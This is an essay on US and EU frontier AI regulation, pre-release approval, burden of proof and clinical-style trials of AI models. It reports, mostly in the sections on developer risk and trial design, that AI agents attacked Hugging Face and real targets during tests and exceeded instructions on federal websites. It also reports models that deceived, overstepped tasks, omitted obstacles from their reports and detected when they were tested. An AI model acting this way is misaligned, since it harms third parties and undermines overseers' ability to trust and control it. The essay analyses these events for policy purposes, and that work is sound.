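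The EU AI Act demands more of developers. The developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the category for the most capable models, must evaluate it, try to break its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can run its own evaluations, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and restrict or recall a model.

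Most large developers have also signed a code of practice that commits them to sending the Commission's AI Office a safety report before a model goes on sale. This resembles a drug application, except that the developer does not have to wait for an answer. Europe therefore has compulsory testing and a strong power of recall, but its rules for general-purpose models do not require approval.

### The White House and Anthropic's models

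The Trump administration had no interest in anything like approval until the spring of 2026. Officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Their attitude changed after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, the model that also changed Amodei's mind. In May the White House considered an "FDA for AI", then dropped the idea.

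President Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. It lets federal agencies review a new frontier model for up to 30 days, but only if the developer volunteers it, and it rules out mandatory licensing. A developer may release its model without asking for a review or hearing back from the agencies.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without using the new order. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for the models after researchers found ways around their safeguards (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The department can use such a letter to require one company to get a licence without first publishing a rule. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even when that person lives in the United States.

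An export restriction can therefore work as a general ban if the company can't tell its customers' nationalities. Anthropic said the rule was so complex to enforce that it had to shut the models down. Fable came back some weeks later with tighter safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models than before. OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

This account comes from *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño dislikes the FDA's approach but calls the White House's version "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways. The FDA follows an established process and has to decide on technical grounds, while nobody outside the government knows what made Fable too dangerous to offer or what later made it safe enough.

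Londoño has good reason to say that standards were missing. In his account, another company raised concerns about Fable's safeguards, and the government gave its evidence verbally, without a report from expert evaluators. Anthropic then had to negotiate in private to get the restrictions lifted. He is a little generous to the FDA, which kept its rejection letters confidential until 2025. But AI developers in June 2026 could not find out in advance what kind of testing the government expected, as drug companies can with the FDA.

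Recent events only partly support the claim that approval already exists in practice. The Fable case was a recall, because Anthropic expanded access to its models without waiting for permission and the government stepped in afterwards. The GPT-5.6 case is closer to approval, because OpenAI held back an unreleased model at the government's request. A developer that has just seen a rival lose its best products for several weeks will probably wait for informal permission, whatever the order says. For cautious companies, that would amount to approval, even though the law still allowed them to go ahead. Two cases in one summer are too few to show that every developer now behaves this way.

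Londoño reports Anthropic's claim that it had worked with officials to test the model and received assurances that it was safe. If that is right, the government punished a company that had cooperated, and volunteering for the tests did not protect it. This evidence does not support his further conclusion that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation.

Londoño's broader claim has some support from people with very different politics. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write for Transformer, a newsletter that favours strict AI rules. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, they say that a Senate bill requiring approval for each model would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

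The White House still describes its policy as voluntary. In August it asked AI companies to review a new safety framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees this as a choice to keep self-regulation. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and reviews by company boards. A morally binding commitment gives the government no new legal power over releases. The government still has export controls, but developers cannot tell from the episode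 with Anthropic when it will use them again.

### The bills in Congress

Londoño wants Congress to replace this improvisation with a published procedure. The first serious attempt was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. According to Roll Call (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that drew heavy criticism. Bullock, a lawyer, called the bill the best federal framework yet but thought this provision would make it do more harm than good overall.

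In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. It relied on transparency, independent audits and incident reports, and gave the government an emergency power. It would still have overridden some state law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had passed 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor.

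Two stronger proposals followed. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft, on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Celeste Maloy, its only Republican backer, said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

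Hashim and colleagues find that these two proposals and the revised FRONTIER Act share a basic structure. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows their account of the three proposals and adds the laws and orders already in force, as well as a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October.

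| Law or proposal | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who tests | Who bears the burden of proof | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | The developer | The state, if it accuses a developer of breaking the law | The developer may release |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The developer must assess and reduce risks, but the Commission must justify a restriction | The developer may release |
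| Trump's order of 2 June | In force | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | Nobody | The developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not passed | Independent verification organisations | The government, if it wants to block a model | The developer may release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the company | The developer must meet set standards, but the government must act to block a model | The developer may apparently release a model that meets the standards |
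| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | Independent verification organisations | The developer | The developer must wait |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | The government, in court | The developer may release |

Only the MONITOR Act clearly requires approval. Hashim and colleagues call it a licensing regime, but it licenses models rather than companies, so every new frontier model would need its own licence.

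They still consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it reaches further in several ways. Developers would have to let the government test a model before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. The draft would also make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. But developers could still release a model unless the Commerce Secretary acted to block it. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the draft, and adding one sentence that forbids release until the Secretary agrees would make it an approval law.

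The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The government could therefore block a model without having said beforehand what a developer must achieve, which is a milder form of the problem Londoño describes. Requiring a licence, as the MONITOR Act would, does not solve this problem unless somebody also writes down what a developer must do to get one.

### Who has to go to court

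A power to block models can be strong or nearly useless, depending on who has to persuade a judge. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were discussing a bill with such a power in September. Under the draft, the government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care for developers and override state AI laws, according to Reuters. The talks involved Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. No text was public at that point, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get or who would run the tests.

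Anthropic's draft would instead require the Commerce Department to petition a court before it could stop a model, and to convince the judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

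The word "imminent" could matter as much as the procedure. Suppose tests show a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the developer plans to publish its weights. The release would be irreversible immediately, but the attack might come two years later or never. A government lawyer could show that the risk was grave and still struggle to show that it was imminent.

Hashim argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now, partly because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft fits poorly with the government veto that Amodei called for in June. Anthropic later said it would revise the draft's wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough". Hashim does think the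 draft's provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research are good.

Anthropic has an obvious reason to want judges involved, because in June it lost two products to a decision made without published standards or a written expert evaluation. A judge who owes the government no deference protects developers well from an official with a grudge, but can also seriously hinder an official who is right. The Senate version would probably strike a better balance for models that nobody can recall after release, because the model would stay unreleased while the judge considered the case. However, the developer of a safe model might lose months to a mistaken order.

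Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt models, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start around July 2028, near the end of the one or two years that Hinton thinks remain.

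## Should a company have to prove safety before release?

Making developers wait for permission is worthwhile only if the wait prevents more harm than it causes. The case for approval rests on five premises:

1. A released model can do grave harm that nobody can undo.
2. Competition pushes developers to take more risk than the public would accept.
3. Tests can tell dangerous models from safe ones.
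4. A regulator will act on the test results better than the developer would.
5. The harm that approval prevents is greater than the cost of the delay.

The third premise depends on whether anyone can design a good trial of an AI model, and the fourth depends on who runs the trials and who decides. Later sections cover both. Evidence already exists on the other three.

### Harm that nobody can undo

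Withdrawing a model does not undo the theft of hospital records or the death of a teenager, and a developer that has published the model's weights cannot withdraw it.

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from what models can already do. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both models it released in November meet this threshold. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, replies that attackers already exploit insecure code without advanced AI, and that the remedy is better security. However, he concedes that AI has changed the economics of such attacks. If they become much cheaper, attacks that are now rare could become common.

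Regulators usually get some warning that a drug is dangerous, because it harms patients one at a time and they can act after the hundredth case. They would probably get similar warning about a companion chatbot that harmed teenagers, but they might get none before the first disaster if a model helped someone release an engineered virus. The argument for requiring proof of safety before release is therefore strongest for weapons and cyberattacks, and weaker for the child-safety cases Tegmark wants to start with.

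A rule about release would not have covered one of the worst incidents of 2026 either. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety evaluation. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups asked the Senate to require independent evaluation before companies deploy models, whether internally or externally. In their letter, the groups called for binding safety standards but did not say that a developer must wait for permission.

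### Do developers take too much risk?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a launch would earn a developer $5 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the public would be better off without the launch. But a company worth $200 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $2 billion, and it would go ahead if it considered only its own money.

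A company that delays a release risks losing users to rivals. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) notes that when OpenAI held back a model in September, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He thinks Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have an even stronger incentive to ignore safety concerns because they are behind.

Companies have rushed AI launches. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot threatened some users and told another that it loved them. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date.

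AI companies have also held models back. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. A race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence against the second premise. In August it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model, and it slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and an indefinite hold on its largest planned run. The company also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after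 agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company paused training again in late September after its agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites.

This restraint came at a difficult time for OpenAI's business. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) cites reports that the company's operating loss was $12.3 billion in one quarter and that its revenue of $6.7 billion disappointed investors. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter.

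On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jackson reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its instructions to finish a task. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Jackson says OpenAI scrapped the launch. Both are partly right, because OpenAI dropped that version but kept the underlying model for later ones. OpenAI published its safety report on the successor, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), seven weeks later.

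It is hard to tell how much those seven weeks improved safety. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes and summarises, the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. These comparisons are with GPT-6, so they don't show whether the new models met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet or whether OpenAI lowered it.

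刘 quotes online commenters who suspected that the August pause was marketing or an excuse for a disappointing training run. Jackson doubts that the September decision was marketing, because investors had reacted badly to talk of unsafe models. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny that month, and its announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A company may be more careful than usual in those circumstances.

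OpenAI's written policy also leaves room for pressure to influence its release decisions. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company promises not to deploy a model with High capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. However, the company's leaders can reject the advice of their safety group. The framework's second version, from April 2025, also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI publicly discloses the change and judges that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

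So the second premise is false if it means that developers always put speed first. But an approval law has to deal with the least careful frontier developer, and OpenAI's restraint is weak evidence of what Meta or SpaceXAI will do. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, as one would expect if their companies want to be more careful but fear losing ground by slowing down alone.

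### What delay has cost in medicine

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the classic study of the drawbacks of drug approval, the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether patients had gained from the 1962 law that made companies prove a drug effective before selling it.

He first estimated how many new drugs companies would have launched without the law. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he built an equation that predicted the number of new drugs each year from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year, but the actual average was 16.

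Peltzman used sales to check whether the 25 drugs lost each year would have been useful. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, doctors should have learned from experience, and new drugs should have lost market share within a few years, but they mostly kept it. From prices and sales, Peltzman estimated that each year's new drugs were worth $491 million to patients before the law and $82 million after it. He concluded that the law cost patients $330–400 million a year, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

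Peltzman also checked this against the American Medical Association's assessments of individual drugs. Even when he assumed that nearly every drug the association had doubts about was a waste of money, the waste came to only about a third of the earlier drugs' value.

Something besides the law may have been reducing the number of new drugs, which had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributes the earlier fall to market conditions, but his equation relies on only 15 years of data. His comparison with Britain is harder to dismiss. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. If chemists had run out of ideas, the number of new drugs should have fallen in Britain too.

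Peltzman's use of sales to judge effectiveness is less convincing. While he was writing, the FDA was acting on a National Academy of Sciences review of drugs approved before 1962. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many were combinations or copies rather than the new molecules he studied. But doctors had prescribed these products for years, so steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works.

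Peltzman's main result also concerns effectiveness rather than safety. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the market under the older law. His larger study did consider safety. According to Reason (1973), a libertarian magazine, he weighed two extra years of testing against preventing a thalidomide-type disaster. He concluded that losses from unsafe drugs sold too hastily had been trivial compared with the gains from innovation. However, those losses occurred under a law that already required safety evidence, so they can't show what would have happened without such a law, which is closer to the position of AI today.

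### Beta blockers, faster reviews and vaccines

Critics of the FDA often bring up beta blockers, a class of heart drug. The agency approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for angina or high blood pressure until the 1970s. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites experts who think these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

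In a well-known version of that estimate, the pharmacologist William Wardell calculated in the 1970s that practolol, a beta blocker British doctors were already prescribing, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. In 1975 its maker restricted it after it damaged patients' eyes and abdomens, leaving some blind. Large trials later showed that safer beta blockers do save people who have had heart attacks, so the American delay probably led to preventable deaths, although it also kept Americans from taking practolol.

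Company fees sped up the FDA's reviews after 1992, and researchers later studied the effects. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that patients and drug makers together gained $18–31 billion, which it converts into 180,000–310,000 years of life. It also estimates that unsafe drugs approved under the faster system led to the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. But Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although the FDA disputed their data. Neither study is an argument for abolishing approval, because the reform kept the requirement and paid for more reviewers.

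In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) calculated what a six-month delay to the COVID-19 vaccines would cost. He assumed 500,000 American deaths a year and a vaccine that prevented 90% of them. He valued each death at $2.1 million, a low figure because most of the victims were old or ill. On those assumptions, the delay would cost about $470 billion. Including the cost of closed schools and businesses raised the total to between $680 billion and $2 trillion. Mulligan assumed the six-month delay rather than measuring how long the FDA took, but his calculation shows that delay can be far more expensive in an emergency than in an ordinary year. Delaying an AI model that could find and repair dangerous flaws in hospital software might be a similar case.

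These studies don't provide a figure for AI. Patients who wait for the first treatment for a disease have nothing in the meantime, but people who wait for a new AI model can keep using the old one, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. However, drugs sell for decades, while *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts the life of an AI model at 10 to 15 months. A model could therefore be obsolete before a year-long review ended.

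### A break-even calculation

The fifth premise becomes easier to examine with numbers. Approval breaks even when

months of delay × monthly benefit = probability of catastrophe × harm × share of catastrophes prevented.

The monthly benefit is how much more users gain each month from the new model than from the old one. The last term includes only catastrophes that the developer would not have prevented on its own. All the numbers below are invented.

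Suppose a safety review delays release by three months and the model is worth an extra $2 billion a month, so the delay costs $6 billion. Suppose also that a catastrophe would do $6 trillion of harm, and that the review would prevent half of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The review is then worth its cost if releasing the model without it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe.

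| Case (all numbers invented) | Delay | Monthly benefit | Share prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 months | $2 billion | 50% | 1 in 500 |
| Slow regulator | 12 months | $2 billion | 50% | 1 in 125 |
| Very useful model | 3 months | $20 billion | 50% | 1 in 50 |
| Poor tests | 3 months | $2 billion | 5% | 1 in 50 |

The third premise matters so much because poor tests weaken the case for approval as much as a tenfold rise in the model's value would.

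The formula leaves out false alarms. If the regulator held up one safe model in 20 for a further year, the average cost would rise by $1.2 billion. The formula also leaves out models that nobody builds because approval is too expensive. Peltzman worried mainly about products that were never made, rather than those that were late.

Nobody knows the probability for a real model, and people arguing about approval may disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. Someone who fears human extinction can also assign a harm so large that almost any delay passes the test. But the formula can still narrow the argument. Ben Lorica is cautious about new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he still calls short delays for safety testing "a reasonable compromise", though he might object to a delay of a year.

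### Large companies and foreign rivals

Requiring approval favours companies that can afford to apply. If each application cost $50 million (another invented figure), OpenAI could cover it with less than 1% of one quarter's revenue, but a university lab could not afford it. Supporters reply that the law would cover only frontier models, which small companies can't afford to train anyway. That holds as long as the threshold rises as technology improves, because a fixed computing-power threshold would cover more small developers as chips became cheaper.

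Requiring approval could also hurt the leading company. If its new model waited three months for approval while rivals sold models just below the threshold, the rivals would have time to catch up.

The threat from abroad is more serious. Castro argues that foreign developers will keep publishing open-weight models that anyone can download, so American companies would bear the cost without much reducing the danger. According to Condon, President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China. OpenAI expects advanced hacking ability to spread beyond a few American labs before long.

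If this objection is right, approval would prevent a smaller share of catastrophes. If half of the catastrophes it would otherwise have stopped still happened through foreign models, the break-even probability in the starting example would double to 1 in 250. Mulligan found a similar substitution effect in medicine. While Americans waited for a vaccine, they turned to substitutes that the FDA did not regulate, such as closing schools, and some of these did harm.

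Still, a delay can help even if the same ability eventually becomes available elsewhere. If foreign models were six months behind, a three-month review would leave the American developer ahead, and software companies could use those months to fix the weaknesses that the model had found, provided they had early access to it. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* supports such access for defenders, and an approval law could allow it, much as the FDA lets patients in a trial take a drug not yet on sale. The argument is weaker if foreign models are only weeks behind.

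### What the regulator does not know

Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. A regulator who doesn't understand the models can also become timid. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) quotes two scholars who argued that "a fearful regulator" demands unnecessary tests to protect himself in case something goes wrong.

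The usual reply is that a regulator need not know as much as the company, because the company has to produce the evidence. The FDA, for example, does not invent drugs or run most of the trials. But its reviewers must be able to spot a bad study, and they have decades of similar trials to learn from. An AI regulator would have very few such trials at first.

Castro adds that officials could use their power for political ends. In his example, the government could have held up all of Anthropic's products during the company's dispute with the Department of War. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. They might also improve on current practice, since the Commerce Department has already forced two Anthropic models off the market without either.

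### Software and free speech

Castro compares releasing an AI model to publishing, where American law generally punishes unlawful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission first. Courts have not settled how far that principle protects software. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption code on the internet, although the court later withdrew the opinion. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code is speech but let a judge ban a program for unlocking DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

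A law that blocked models for breaking into computer networks would have a good chance of being upheld under the 2001 reasoning. A law that blocked a chatbot for what it told teenagers about suicide would be harder to defend, because the harm comes from the meaning of the words. Tegmark's first step may therefore be the hardest to defend in court, though it may also be the easiest to get through Congress.

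The Supreme Court has also limited licensing systems for speech, ruling in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a state film censor must go to court quickly and must prove that a film is unprotected. Approval regulation instead requires the company to prove that its model is safe. If courts treated the release of a model like the release of a film, Congress would have to write a law much closer to Anthropic's draft than to the MONITOR Act.

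### Who has to prove what

An approval requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, a government veto puts it on officials, and liability puts it on the injured person after the harm. These rules lead to the same result when the evidence is clear, but the evidence about frontier models is often unclear.

Who bears the burden of proof can decide whether a model is released, even if the safety limit is the same. Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never does anything dangerous. They can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of such runs, but with a million users a day, it could still misbehave thousands of times. If the law required the developer to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without dangerous behavior, and this model would stay off the market. If the law required the government to show a rate above 1 in 10,000,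 officials would lack the evidence to block the model, and the developer could release it.

OpenAI faced this problem in August, when it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities. It put the burden of proof on itself and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, less than four weeks later. Under an approval law, the regulator would have decided whether those safeguards were enough, whereas Anthropic's draft would have required the government to convince a judge that Astra posed an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI's inability to rule out Critical capabilities would almost certainly not have met that standard.

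The case for making developers prove safety is partly about incentives. The developer knows the model best and controls access to it before release. If the government has to prove danger, a developer can protect its launch by not looking hard for problems. Having to prove safety gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly, though also a reason to choose easy tests.

Opponents answer that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use. In May Kevin Hassett, the White House's top economic adviser, talked about releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. No drug has been proven safe in the literal sense. The FDA asks whether the benefits outweigh the known risks, and it accepts evidence with a stated chance of error. A workable AI law would have to specify how much risk is acceptable and how sure the developer must be.

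The burden of proof could also differ between releases. A mistake with a hosted model is often easier to correct than one with open weights. Congress could therefore require developers to prove safety before publishing weights, and require the government to prove danger before blocking a hosted model. Tegmark would probably find this too weak, because an engineered virus would be just as hard to contain if its makers had got their advice from a hosted model.

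## What a clinical-style trial of an AI model would look like

A regulator can keep dangerous models off the market only if tests can distinguish them from safe ones. Tegmark and Hinton want those tests to resemble drug trials. Before each trial, testers would specify the outcome to measure, the comparison to make and the pass mark. People independent of the developer would check the results.

### The parts of a trial

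The table translates the parts of a drug trial for two very different AI products.

| Part | Cancer drug | Companion chatbot | Model that might help hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients with the cancer | Likely users, including teenagers | Computer networks, simulated or real |
| Comparison | Standard treatment or a placebo | No chatbot, or one already on sale | An older model, or hackers without AI |
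| Endpoint | Survival after two years | Suicidal thoughts, or dependence on the chatbot | Share of networks the model breaks into |
| Pass mark | A clear gain in survival | Evidence that the risk rises by less than a stated amount | Break-ins below a stated share |
| Stopping rule | Stop early if the drug is plainly saving or killing patients | Stop if chatbot users are coming to more harm | Cut the connection if the model leaves the test network |
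| Independent review | A committee that sees the results before the company does | The same | Outside testers who keep the full logs |

The result of a trial can depend on what the new model is compared with. If a regulator always compares a new model with the last one it approved, small increases in risk add up. Ten models in a row that each raised a risk by 10% would together raise it by about 160%, and each might pass. Comparing every model with life before AI avoids this, but it counts dangers that older models already pose against the newest one.

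Choosing an endpoint is hard when the worst outcome is rare. Tegmark, for example, proposes a rule that a chatbot must not greatly raise children's risk of suicide, but about 1 in 10,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 dies by suicide each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a trial would need roughly 235,000 teenagers in each group for a year. About a fifth of American high-school students report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, and a trial could detect a rise from 20% to 25% with about 1,100 students in each group. But suicidal thoughts are a surrogate for suicide, as tumour size is for survival in a cancer trial, and a chatbot might change how often teenagers have them without changing how many die.

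A trial meant to rule out harm also needs a different kind of pass mark, since a small trial may find no harm only because it was too small to detect it. In 2008 the FDA addressed this problem by requiring makers of new diabetes drugs to show before approval, with 95% confidence, that the drug did not raise the risk of heart attacks and similar events by more than 80%. Tegmark's standard would need a similar numerical limit in place of the word "greatly".

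Testers have to fix the pass mark and the number of attempts before they start. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. A developer that secretly ran the test 14 times would have a better than even chance of at least one pass to show the regulator.

A trial of an AI model can hurt people who never agreed to take part, whereas a drug trial mostly endangers volunteers. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The stopping rule for an AI trial therefore has to include a way of cutting the model off.

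### Harm to users

Trials work best when the person at risk is the model's user, because testers can recruit users, assign them at random and measure how they fare.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinical-style trial of ChatGPT. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to nine groups, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice, or a voice designed to be more emotionally engaging) with three types of conversation (personal subjects, impersonal subjects, or any subject). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. The researchers had registered their main questions in advance, according to a companion paper, *Investigating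 Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

After allowing for time spent chatting, the researchers found that people who used voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. People who discussed personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but less dependent on the chatbot.

The voices lowered loneliness by only 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, about a twentieth of the standard deviation among participants. With nearly a thousand people, even a difference that small can be statistically significant. A regulator would have to say beforehand how large a difference matters, or a developer could fail a trial over an effect that nobody would notice.

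The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable by the end of the study. This result worries people most, but it is only a correlation because participants chose how long to chat. People having a bad month may have turned to ChatGPT more.

The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. So the trial can compare versions of ChatGPT, but it can't show whether using it is good or bad for people.

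It provides even less evidence about the children Tegmark wants to protect. The participants were 40 years old on average, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot. They spent about five minutes a day on ChatGPT. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, while a teenager attached to a companion chatbot may spend hours with it.

A regulator could fix most of these faults. It could require a companion-chatbot company to enrol teenagers with their parents' consent, include a group without the chatbot, and run the trial for several months with a counsellor on call. For a product already on sale, researchers could pay some users to stop using it. In 2018, economists paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks and found that the participants' well-being improved slightly.

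### Helping a novice do harm

Testers can't recruit terrorists to study how AI might be misused, so they give honest volunteers a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one and see whether AI helps them do it.

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest published trial of this kind in laboratory biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

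The results do not rule out that AI helped. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group would succeed. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results are consistent both with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

There were some signs that AI helped. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to a large increase. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

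The trial could not rule out that the model doubled a novice's chance of success, but it also could not show that the model raised that chance at all. With results this unclear, whether the developer could release the model would depend on who had the burden of proof.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used a cheaper test, in which novices did biology tasks on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. This result is more alarming than the hands-on trial's, but the two don't contradict each other, because the participants and tasks were different. Getting the right answer on a screen may be a poor surrogate for doing the work by hand, so a regulator who saw only the computer test might have greatly overestimated the danger from those models.

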